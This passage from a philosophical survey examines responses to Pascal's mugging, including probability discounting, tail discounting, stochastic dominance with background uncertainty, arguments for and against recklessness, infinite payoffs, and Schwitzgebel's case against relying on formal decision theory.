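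The operators could ask what they can achieve together, which extends Smith and Monton's reply from one person's choices to many people's. On this view, an operator should fire if there are enough other systems, but not if theirs is the only one. It seems odd that an operator would have less reason to fire when no one else can stop the asteroid.

### Outcomes cut into pieces

The rule also needs a way to decide what counts as a single outcome. Suppose the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. Beckstead and Thomas point out that those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If "ten years of happy life" counts as one outcome, the offer is excellent, but if each way of living those years counts separately, the rule ignores all of them and the offer is worthless.

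Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. This handles the ten-year example, but not a dart that could land anywhere on a board where every point has a different value. Each exact point has a probability of zero, so the rule ignores all of them, however low the threshold.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), Cibinel explains that some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which one should ignore. Anyone who ignores tiny probabilities therefore needs a procedure for telling these lotteries apart from the mugger's offer. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that varying the threshold with the context does not help.

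In Kosonen's example of how a circle can arise, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any state of the world with a probability below 2 percent.

| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent compares two options at a time and treats numbers as separate states only when their results differ. Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 percent, so the agent counts them, values A at $20 and prefers it to B. Between B and C, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1 percent, so the agent ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so the agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

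If the agent separates the states once for all three options, B is best and the preferences no longer form a cycle. But removing C, which the agent would not have chosen anyway, makes A better than B.

### Cutting off the tails

Even when the outcomes are clear, ignoring some of them can lead an agent to choose a worse option. An agent who ignores a tiny chance of $1 million will consider it no better than nothing. Kosonen shows that the obvious repair, using the ignored outcomes to break ties, isn't enough. Suppose that the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 3 percent and values each extra dollar equally.

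| Probability of each state | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and sometimes better. The chance of the $100 prize is 1 percent in A and 2 percent in B, small enough for the rule to exclude it from both. In the remaining cases, A gives $10 in 50 out of 99, worth $5.05 on average, and B gives $10 in 49 out of 98, worth $5.00. Someone following the rule would therefore choose A. Monton would add a separate principle against choosing an option that another beats in this way. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the rule would still go wrong where one option *almost* beats another in every state, for instance if B paid a cent less than A in one of them.

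They offer a better version, *tail discounting*. The agent arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small slice of probability at each end. The agent then chooses by the expected value of what remains, using the two ends only to break ties. In the example, cutting 3 percent from each end leaves both options with a 46 percent chance of nothing and a 48 percent chance of $10. Each is worth about $5.11, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B. The dart is no longer a problem either, because the agent removes only the very best and very worst regions of the board.

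Beckstead and Thomas invented this version to give discounting its best chance, but they still reject it. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by trillionths of a percent. Similarly, the agent would risk 10⁸⁰ years of agony with a probability just below the threshold to avoid one bad year with a probability just above it.

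Kosonen adds that tail discounting does not always stop the mugger. Suppose Pascal believes there is one chance in 1,000 that he will go to Heaven and enjoy 10²⁰ happy days there. The probability of an outcome at least as good as the mugger's 10¹⁸ days is then too high for him to ignore. His 10⁻¹⁶ credence in the mugger's promise therefore counts again, and he pays.

This looks like the fanatical side of Cibinel's dilemma, which Cibinel explicitly applies to tail discounting. A defender can answer that the fanaticism has a limit. The mugger gains nothing by promising more than Heaven, because everything above that level falls in the tail that Pascal ignores. Pascal could avoid paying altogether by measuring each offer as a change from what he already expects and ignoring the improbable extremes of that change. Kosonen notes that under this version he must sometimes prefer an option with a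 worse chance of a good result overall.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that agents who ignore tiny probabilities can also lose money for nothing. They violate *Independence*, the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, as long as failure has the same result in both cases. Combining gambles makes every probability smaller, so these agents may ignore a prize they counted before.

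Kosonen's thesis has an example with two lottery tickets. It concerns a related rule, on which people ignore whatever they know to be false, but it works equally well with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000:

- Ticket B pays 1,000 units if at least five of your seven numbers come up, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is worth about 1 unit.
- Ticket A pays a million units if all seven come up. Once five have come up, the chance of the other two is 1 in 100, so the overall chance is 1 in 100,000. You ignore this, and A is worth nothing to you.

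You hold B. The seller offers to let you exchange B for A if five of your numbers come up. You know you would accept, because A's 1-in-100 chance of a million units would then be large enough to count, and would beat the certain thousand from B. Judged now, though, that exchange would turn a ticket worth about 1 unit into a worthless one. So you pay the seller half a unit to withdraw the offer, although you could have kept B for free by declining it later. Someone who maximises expected value would welcome the offer, since A is worth 10 units to them from the start.

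Kosonen points out that grouping similar choices together does not help here. The most direct escape is to decide now to refuse the exchange and stick to that decision. This works, but it means turning down a ticket that you will by then value about ten times as much as your own. Kosonen concludes that problems like these undermine discounting as a theory of how to choose means to one's ends. A practical person might reply that a seller must know their threshold and design the tickets around it to gain half a unit, whereas any stranger can take Pascal's money by naming a large enough number.

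### Ignoring the outlandish instead

Kaczmarek would drop the threshold for individual outcomes, because he dismisses the shifty man's claim of magic but would take an equally improbable bet on snow in Los Angeles. He thinks people may ignore *outlandish* possibilities instead. He first measured outlandishness by how much an event would force you to revise your understanding of the world, and suggested ignoring anything that would require more than a certain amount of revision.

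That version had a serious flaw, because it could allow you to ignore an event with a probability of one half. Suppose a machine in your garage will destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and you think the two theories are equally likely. Destruction is an ordinary event on the first theory and a wild one on the second, so on average it might be far enough away to ignore. Kaczmarek therefore defined an outlandish event as one that happens only in models of the world to which you give very little combined credence.

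This approach keeps car crashes and asteroids in the calculation, because they fit our ordinary picture of the world however rare they are. It seems to explain why people dismiss the mugger better than a threshold does. But it still needs a figure for how little credence a model must have to be ignored, and it permits people to refuse the mugger without requiring them to. It also gives no reason to refuse the devil's tickets if one accepts the terms of the story, because drawing a ball from an urn is not outlandish.

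### Requiring less than expected value

Discounters keep expected value theory but ignore the tiny probabilities that cause trouble. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) instead starts from a much weaker principle and works out how much of expected value theory it can recover.

One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level, and for some level a higher probability. The two options from the tail-discounting example show how this works:

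| Probability of receiving | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| At least $10 | 51% | 51% |
| At least $100 | 1% | 2% |

B dominates A, and would still do so if separate coins or machines determined the two results. Tarsney proposes that choosing an option is irrational if and only if another option dominates it.

This principle alone is too permissive. Keeping the wallet gives Pascal a better chance of at least one happy day, and paying gives him a better chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, so neither option dominates the other and he may choose either. But for the same reason, he could turn down a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten lives to save one for certain.

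Uncertainty about everything the agent's choice doesn't affect makes the principle more demanding. Tarsney compares this to a young woman choosing a retirement fund. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on other assets whose future value she doesn't know. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much of it there is already. Tarsney proves that with enough of this *background uncertainty*, an option with a higher expected value will stochastically dominate its rival. He also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when the advantage comes from a tiny probability of an extreme payoff.

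To see why, compare a certain gain of 1 unit with a gamble that has a probability p of winning v units. Choose any target for the world's total value. The certain gain makes the difference between missing the target and reaching it only if the rest of the world falls short by no more than 1 unit. The gamble does so only if it pays off and the rest of the world falls short by no more than v units. For the gamble to dominate, this has to hold for every target:

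p × (probability of a shortfall up to v) ≥ probability of a shortfall up to 1.

If the background is spread over a range far wider than v, a shortfall of up to v is about v times as likely as a shortfall of up to 1. The condition then becomes p × v ≥ 1, which is the expected value rule. If v is far larger than the spread of the background, raising v further hardly changes the left side, because the left side can never exceed p multiplied by the probability of missing the target at all. When p is small enough, no prize satisfies the condition.

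Suppose the probability density of the background value falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every million units away from the most likely value. Each gamble below has an expected value of 100 units, and the alternative is 1 unit for certain.

| Probability of winning | Prize in units | Does the principle require the gamble? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | Yes |
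| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | No |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10¹⁸ | No |

The agent may refuse any prize, however large, if the probability of winning it is below about one in a million. The same reasoning applies to threats, with gains and losses reversed. This threshold follows from how uncertain the agent is about the rest of the world, so nobody had to choose it.

The argument requires that the background value not depend on which option the agent chooses or how it turns out, and that the total be the sum of the background value and the option's value. The background distribution also needs thick enough tails. A bell curve's tails are too thin, however wide the curve, because they fall off steeply far from the centre. When the background value misses a target far below the centre, nearly every shortfall is smaller than a single unit. The certain gain almost always covers that shortfall,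 while the gamble covers it only when it wins.

It is also strange that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect whether someone on Earth must accept a gamble. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first but defends it. The uncertainty changes how likely each option is to bring total value up to any given level, without changing which result is better.

More practically, an altruist's uncertainty may be too large to protect them. If about 10¹¹ people have ever lived and each had 10,000 happy days, that comes to 10¹⁵ days on Earth alone. Someone who doesn't know whether other galaxies contain life could easily be uncertain on a scale of 10²⁰ days. The threshold for ignoring a probability then drops from one in a million to about 1 in 10²⁰, and an altruistic Pascal with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ has to pay for the promise of 10¹⁸ happy days. He can refuse whatever the mugger promises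 only if his credence is below 10⁻²⁰, so he is again relying on his doubts about the mugger.

Below the probability threshold, the principle neither requires Pascal to pay nor forbids him from paying. Tarsney thinks this is correct, because he considers taking the long shot optional rather than irrational.

What the principle requires in the case of the devil's tickets depends heavily on the background. If the tickets offered years of happy life to strangers, and the background were the one in the table, the principle would require the first seven swaps. These lead to a 99.3 percent chance of 10 million years, and every later swap would be optional. But the person on her deathbed cares only about her own years and knows that without a ticket she will die tonight, so she has no background uncertainty. For her, no ticket dominates any other, so the principle permits her to keep her single year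 or take the fifty-thousandth ticket.

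## Whether refusing long shots costs more than taking them

A principle that lets the person on her deathbed either keep her year or take the fifty-thousandth ticket does not help her judge which is better. If she ranks all the tickets and her ranking is transitive, it is either timid or reckless. Most people would rather be timid, because a reckless person may give up a certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. But several philosophers argue that timidity has worse implications than it appears to, and their arguments are the best case for accepting gambles like the mugger's. Many of them call recklessness "fanaticism".

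### A raffle with better and better machines

A timid person has a natural excuse for refusing one of the devil's swaps, because she already has a good chance of something enormous and even a slight extra risk of losing it all is serious. Beckstead and Thomas constructed a raffle in which she cannot use this excuse. With probability 0.1, someone draws the golden ticket and a machine saves 1,000 lives. She may replace it with a machine that saves 10,000 lives but goes wrong one time in a hundred, and even then saves 999. Each later model saves ten times as many lives as the one before when it works, and one fewer when it goes wrong.

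| Machine | Golden ticket, machine works (0.099) | Golden ticket, machine goes wrong (0.001) | No golden ticket (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1st replacement | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 2nd replacement | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| 1,000th replacement | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0 |

Each replacement puts one more life at risk, and it is 99 times as likely to save ten times as many people as it is to lose that one life. Refusing any of them seems unreasonable. Yet the thousandth replacement offers 10¹⁰⁰³ lives at a probability of 0.099, compared with the original 1,000 lives at 0.1. Someone who thinks no number of lives could make up for that slight drop in probability must refuse at least one replacement, unless her ranking is not transitive.

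Raising the limit on utility only postpones the refusal. Suppose an agent values lives saved by the formula used earlier, with a limit of 10¹⁵ units. She accepts the first 29 replacements and refuses the thirtieth, because going from 10³² lives to 10³³ at a probability of 0.099 adds only about 0.0009 units, while a 0.001 probability of saving one life is worth 0.001. Perhaps extra years of one's own life eventually stop mattering, but it is much harder to believe that a 9.9 percent chance of saving another 9 × 10³² people matters less than a 0.1 percent chance of saving one.

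A limit on utility can also distort choices at ordinary odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin flip gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives you 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than the extra happy years. Tail discounting avoids this result because neither heads nor tails is improbable.

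A limit on utility also doesn't rule out strange long shots. In one example, historians in a utopia are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would give the same benefit to only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible. If the past was good, total utility is already near the limit, so the first policy adds almost none. The second policy could therefore have the higher expected utility, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

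### Lives in another galaxy

The utopians' choice depends on a past they cannot change. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid ranking has this kind of problem, provided the good in question can exist far away without losing its value. Suppose we can create lives here but cannot influence a distant galaxy, and the chances are as follows.

| Good lives | Probability 1 in 10 | Probability 1 in 100 trillion | Otherwise |
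|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever we do | 10³⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Created here by the small project | 0 | 10³⁰ | 0 |
| Created here by the large project | 10⁴² | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a limit of 10¹⁵ units prefers the small project, even though the large one would create a trillion times as many lives and is ten trillion times as likely to succeed. The large project succeeds only when the distant galaxy is already full of good lives, so success adds about one unit, for an expected gain of 0.1. The small project succeeds only when the distant galaxy is empty, so success adds nearly 10¹⁵ units, for an expected gain of 10. If the agent knew that the distant galaxy was empty, she would overwhelmingly prefer the large project.

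This objection to timidity is less decisive than it looks. It relies on the plausible principle that lives we cannot affect make no difference to which project is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this principle Separability and proves that it cannot be true in general if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

His proof uses three lotteries, W, X and Y, whose prizes are happy lives. W is a St. Petersburg game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. It creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, and so on, doubling with each further toss. A separate coin toss determines the outcomes of X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, these outcomes are swapped.

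| Bonus coin | First heads on toss | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Heads | 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on. W creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. If W runs both here and in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that replacing the local W with X makes things worse, and that replacing the distant W with Y makes them worse still. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the replacements have not made things worse.

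Reckless people therefore have to let distant lives matter too, at least when they face gambles with infinitely many outcomes. They can still say that they handle the two projects sensibly, because Separability may hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell proves that this restricted version, with some other plausible assumptions, still leads to recklessness. He leaves open whether it is true, since the obvious reason to believe it is that distant lives are irrelevant, and that reason would support the unrestricted version too. Still, going wrong with three outcomes seems worse than going wrong with infinitely many. The galaxies example therefore counts against timidity, though less than it first appeared to.

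A timid person could also keep Separability by setting a separate limit on the value of each galaxy and adding the two values together. The state of one galaxy would then never affect the importance of a change in the other. But once a distant galaxy was near its limit, no improvement there could make up for a large loss here, even if the improvement involved vastly more people.

### Egypt and the Indus Valley

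Wilkinson defends recklessness outright, and first questions the intuition against it. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat even 1 percent as zero, their intuition is a poor guide to what to do about a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is a fair reason to distrust the feeling that Pascal must refuse. But people also rely on intuition when they judge that each of the devil's swaps is an improvement, so the studies do not clearly support either side.

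Wilkinson's four arguments for recklessness assume that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, with no upper limit, but they do not assume that one should maximise expected value. The table shows what else each argument assumes.

| Argument | Premises in place of expected value |
|---|---|
| Chain of ever larger, slightly less likely payoffs | Transitivity, and the claim that a large enough payoff can always make up for some slight loss of probability |
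| Changing the scale | Transitivity, stochastic dominance, and the claim that multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes a ranking |
| Egyptology | What happened in the remote past never changes a ranking |
| Indology | Stochastic dominance, the Egyptology premise, and a principle about what one would think after learning more |

The chain is a version of Beckstead and Thomas's main argument, and Wilkinson concedes that someone who dislikes recklessness enough could reject its second premise.

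The scale argument is an objection to putting a limit on utility. An agent with our usual limit of 10¹⁵ prefers a 90 percent chance of 2 units of value to 1 unit for certain. If both payoffs are multiplied by 10¹⁷, she prefers the certain one, because it already gives her 99 percent of the limit. Wilkinson finds this incoherent if the units already measure moral value, because every added unit is then by definition an improvement of the same size. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold avoids the inconsistency, but has to let a tiny difference in probability near the threshold outweigh any difference in value.

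The Egyptology argument comes from population ethics, where philosophers used it against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. That view implies that whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Limits on utility have the same flaw. The agent with a limit of 10¹⁵ prefers creating 10¹⁵ good lives for certain to an even chance of creating 10¹⁶. If she discovered that 10¹⁶ good lives had already existed in the distant past, she would prefer the gamble.

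A timid person might avoid this by adopting a rule that ignores any fixed amount of past value. Wilkinson directs his Indology argument at someone who adopts this rule. He starts with a safe option and a risky one that she doesn't consider better, although its expected value is higher. He then adds uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Tarsney's result about background uncertainty implies that if she is uncertain enough about the past, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, so she has to prefer it. But if she studied the Indus Valley until she knew exactly what had happened, the past would be a fixed amount of value whatever she found, and she would again consider the risky option no better.

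So she knows what she would conclude with more information, yet has to conclude the opposite now. Wilkinson considers this "far more absurd than simply accepting Fanaticism". His argument relies on what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. This principle is very plausible, but a reckless person cannot accept it either, because of the St. Petersburg game.

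### Gambles better than all their prizes

Suppose the prizes in the St. Petersburg game are units of utility instead of dollars. The game's expected value is infinite and every prize is finite, so someone who maximises expected value prefers playing the game to receiving any of its prizes. If she is offered two separate games, she would give up whatever she wins in the first to play the second. Yet before either begins, the second game is no better than the first, because both have the same prizes and odds.

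Her preferences violate a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call *prospect-outcome dominance*, which says that if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is the better gamble. They prove that any reckless ranking, not only one based on expected value, must violate either this principle or an even more plausible one, which says that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

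Buchak's cautious agent is a good example, because she does not maximise expected value. With the risk function r(p) = p², and every happy day counting equally, one can build a game for her step by step:

- A 1/2 chance has a weight of 1/4, so she prefers a 1/2 chance of 5 days to 1 day for certain.
- A 1/4 chance has a weight of 1/16, so she prefers a 1/4 chance of 81 days to 5 days for certain.
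- A 1/8 chance has a weight of 1/64, so she prefers a 1/8 chance of 5,185 days to 81 days for certain.

If we continue without end, we can combine all the prizes in one game that pays 5 days with probability 1/2, 81 days with probability 1/4, 5,185 days with probability 1/8 and so on. The game is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of 81 days, which she already prefers to 5 days for certain. It is also at least as good as a 1/8 chance of 5,185 days, which she prefers to 81 days for certain. She therefore prefers the game to every prize in it. The construction works for any reckless agent, since recklessness guarantees that some prize is large enough at each step.

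None of the timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine has this problem. A reckless person may answer that nobody could offer such a game, but de Blanc's theorem implies that an agent who gives some credence to every computable hypothesis faces similar gambles whatever it does. Russell also thinks there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like.

Toby Ord defends unbounded utility in *Evaluating the Infinite* by using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many different sizes. A half chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is worth exactly half as much as playing it, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives both the same infinite value. This removes one common reason for putting a limit on utility. But the game's value depends on how one adds up the prizes. If ω is the basic infinite number, the game is worth roughly log₂ ω when one adds them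 in order of size, and ω when one goes through the coin tosses. Either way, the game is worth more than any of its prizes, so the conflict with prospect-outcome dominance remains.

The same kind of game undermines the Indology argument. Russell imagines two independent games, the second of which pays slightly more at the same odds. The second game is better by stochastic dominance. But once you know what it paid, you would rather have the unplayed first game. Since this holds whatever the second game pays, Negative Reflection implies that the second game is not better. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore give up either recklessness or Negative Reflection. Wilkinson needs Negative Reflection to argue for recklessness, so the premises of his best argument cannot all be true.

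Russell finds no persuasive argument for recklessness in either the distant galaxies or the Indus Valley case, but he does not conclude that recklessness is false. In both cases, a simple general principle counts against recklessness, but a restricted version of it, combined with extra assumptions, supports recklessness. For example, Negative Reflection can be limited to questions with finitely many answers, and a principle like this, together with the Egyptology premise and some other assumptions, implies that one must be reckless about either benefits or harms. Russell calls the situation "unstable" and says that all the consistent views are very strange. That verdict seems right on the arguments so far, since people have to accept some odd results whether they refuse long shots or take them.

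### Infinite payoffs

Bostrom's mugger assured Pascal that everything on offer was finite, but a reckless Pascal wouldn't need that assurance, because he would gamble on infinite rewards too. However many happy days he could have for certain, and however tiny the probability, he would prefer that probability of some vast but finite number of happy days. Living happily forever is better still, so he would also prefer the same probability of living happily forever to the certain days. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference *infinity obsession*.

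Recklessness about infinite payoffs is more extreme than recklessness about finite ones. A reckless person promised a finite payoff may still refuse because the probability is too low for a payoff of that size, but no probability above zero is too low for an infinite payoff. Ord's hyperreal numbers let one prefer a higher chance of heaven to a lower one, but any positive real probability of a payoff worth ω still beats every gamble whose possible payoffs are all finite.

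Wilkinson accepts this consequence. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, you can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Recklessness and stochastic dominance together imply that funding the research is better. Wilkinson's intuition is that it is not, but he trusts his arguments more.

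Beckstead and Thomas describe a more disturbing case, in which our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can use their resources to build an excellent finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but they keep going because they never become completely certain.

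In practice, the two aims may not conflict so badly. A civilisation that survives and flourishes does well by finite standards and is also in the best position to find an infinite payoff, if there is one. But a reckless person would still have strange reasons for ordinary choices. Their main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until someone discovers how to make life infinitely good, with the awfulness of lung cancer only a minor consideration.

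### Small changes to large probabilities

The intuition against recklessness is usually about tiny probabilities, but Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that it should also cover tiny changes in probability. A voter, for example, usually raises her candidate's chance of winning very slightly from, say, 50 percent, not from zero. Someone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast good should presumably also object to giving it up to raise the chance of that good from 50 percent to 50 percent plus one in a billion.

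Tarsney proves that nobody can follow this intuition fully and consistently. His argument works for any number of equally likely states, but three are enough to show the pattern. The table measures outcomes in happy days.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the 1st trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the 2nd trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the 3rd trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

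Each trade adds one day in every state and takes away four days in one of them. With a million states, each trade would add one day in every state and take away 1,000,001 days in one, which has a probability of one in a million. Someone who always accepts such a small risk for a sure extra day, however large the possible loss, will accept every trade. After a million trades, one for each state, they will have exactly one day fewer than they started with, whatever happens, so they must prefer the first option to the last even though they prefer each option to the one before it.

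To avoid this circle, one would have to deny that a better outcome is preferable to a worse one when both are certain, or claim that some outcomes are so good that nothing could improve them. Both seem much harder to accept than giving up part of the intuition.

Familiar timid rules avoid the circle because they follow the intuition only some of the time, so people who adopt them to avoid being swayed by tiny differences in probability will often be swayed anyway. Someone who uses tail discounting ignores the extremes of each gamble, but if the probability of human extinction is 50 percent, they care about a tiny reduction in it exactly as much as someone who maximises expected value. Someone with a limit on utility who thinks we will probably have an excellent future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain, because a life saved in an already excellent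 world adds very little utility.

Tarsney's middle position allows an agent to have no preference in some of these cases. Such an agent could treat each choice as settling her preference from then on. In the table, she could accept the first two trades, but she would then have to refuse the third, which offers three days. Her earlier choices would commit her to preferring what she has to the original four days, and four days are better than three. This lets her resist small shifts in probability for a long time without ending up worse off for certain. Pascal could refuse on the same grounds, but he could not say that paying would have been a mistake, because he has no preference for keeping the wallet either.

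### What a defender of other tools would have to accept

If the arguments against refusal succeed despite Russell's doubts, Hilton can no longer say that only people who rely on expected value have to worry about the mugger. Someone who has never calculated an expected value may well believe the claims these arguments rely on, such as that betterness is transitive and that remote events are irrelevant. If those claims lead to recklessness, then for any fixed credence in the mugger's honesty there is a promise large enough to make paying the better option. Advice against paying, whether from a checklist or a committee, would then be wrong, just as it would be wrong to advise the person on her deathbed to keep her year whatever the devil offered.

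Hilton could instead reject one of the premises, but he would have to say which one and accept the consequences. He might have to accept, for example, that the right choice here can depend on how many people live in a galaxy nobody can reach.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is true. Suppose that she and each theory she takes seriously rank simple gambles by expected utility, and that she follows the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. If even one of their utility functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so she is reckless.

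The same arithmetic applies to someone who treats expected value as one consideration among many. Suppose Pascal gives a weight of 999 in 1,000 to a theory on which the value of happy days has an upper limit, and 1 in 1,000 to a theory that counts every day equally. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, he will hand over his wallet for any promise of more than 10¹⁹ days. Giving expected value a small role only increases the number of days the mugger has to promise. To keep his wallet, Pascal has to cap the influence of expected value, as Karnofsky's cluster thinking does, and if his ranking is transitive, he is then timid. Beckstead and Thomas mention another option, following only the theory one finds most credible, which would protect Pascal as long as that theory is not reckless.

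Even if recklessness is correct, other tools could still help deal with error. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld separates the problem that the theory recommends sacrifices for tiny chances of vast benefits from the problem that people estimate such chances badly. He also suggests a reason to expect overestimates. If Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, his errors do not cancel, because guessing 10⁻¹⁵ when the truth is 10⁻¹⁶ adds far more to the expected value than guessing 10⁻¹⁷ takes away.

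Correcting for such errors can also make Pascal more willing to hand over his wallet. In Russell's model, a probability estimate as low as 10⁻²⁰ is more likely to be too low than too high, and Pascal should multiply it by about 1,500. He should then accept an offer from an especially suspicious mugger even if its expected value before the correction was only a thousandth of the value of his wallet.

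## Whether one can do without a general theory of choice

Someone who finds recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity all unacceptable can still refuse to adopt a general rule for ranking gambles. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, recommends this as a fourth option that Beckstead and Thomas overlooked. Hilton claimed that the mugging troubles only people with a single decision tool, and wanted other tools alongside expected value. Schwitzgebel goes further, because he thinks no formal tool has to cover the devil's tickets.

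### A tool with limits

The philosopher Schwitzgebel uses "formal decision theory" to mean mathematical rules for choosing, such as maximising expected utility. People made sensible and foolish decisions for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote down such a rule. He sees the rules as models of rational choice that are designed for a certain type of decision and, like all models, simplify. He thinks a person can drop a rule that leads to paradox without being irrational.

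He had earlier defended a version of Nicolausian discounting. He now explains that once a probability is low enough, he stops trusting the calculation altogether. He did not want a sharp threshold that left the calculation otherwise unchanged. He gives no figure for "low enough" because he thinks there is no exact boundary.

One of his comparisons is with physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both very well confirmed and both appear completely general, but nobody has reconciled them, so it is reasonable not to apply both to every problem. This is a good reason to stay calm when a successful theory fails in an extreme case. But physicists usually respond to such a failure by looking for a better theory, and Beckstead and Thomas's proof already covers any better theory of choice that ranks gambles.

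Schwitzgebel also argues that reasonable people can use different formal theories, such as different theories of risk, so it can't always be irrational to defy any given one. That is fair, but each of those theories has one of the three unwelcome features, so being free to choose among them doesn't help.

Schwitzgebel's comparison with infinite cases is stronger. The St. Petersburg game has infinite expected value with or without an extra $1,000, so simply comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer the extra money. Some supporters of formal theory already accept that it breaks down here. Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes have argued that, on standard physics, almost every action probably has infinitely many good and bad consequences. The expected value of buying a sandwich is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If they are right, anyone who uses expected value in daily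 life already leaves out the extremely distant future, and Schwitzgebel can ask why leaving out extremely small probabilities would be worse.

When a calculation produces infinity minus infinity, the user can see that it has failed, because the expression has no answer. Each of the devil's tickets, by contrast, has a finite expected value, 9.99 times that of the one before, and the arithmetic is the same at the tenth swap as at the ten-thousandth. Someone who stops trusting the calculation between those two swaps does so because she dislikes its conclusion. That may be a good reason, but she is then relying on her own judgement about which tickets are better, and the proof applies to judgements as well as to formulas.

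### The exchange with Chappell

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raised this objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. He asked which of three things Schwitzgebel believed: that some informal theory gives better verdicts, which looks impossible; that nobody can know what one ought to do; or that there is no fact of the matter. Chappell thought it would be misleading to blame formal theories if either of the last two were true. The proper lesson would be that "normativity itself" breaks down, meaning that these cases have no right answer.

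Schwitzgebel answered that a sufficiently informal theory might be something like "do the reasonable thing". He is willing to say that one should take the ticket for ten years and refuse the one for 10⁵⁰⁰ years. On the devil's terms, the second ticket has about a 61 percent chance of working, so he seems to object more to the size of the number than to the odds. He also thinks transitivity is generally reasonable, but he won't promise in advance to follow it in every conceivable case. He would not make that promise even about the law of non-contradiction, so he denies that withholding the promise amounts to rejecting transitivity.

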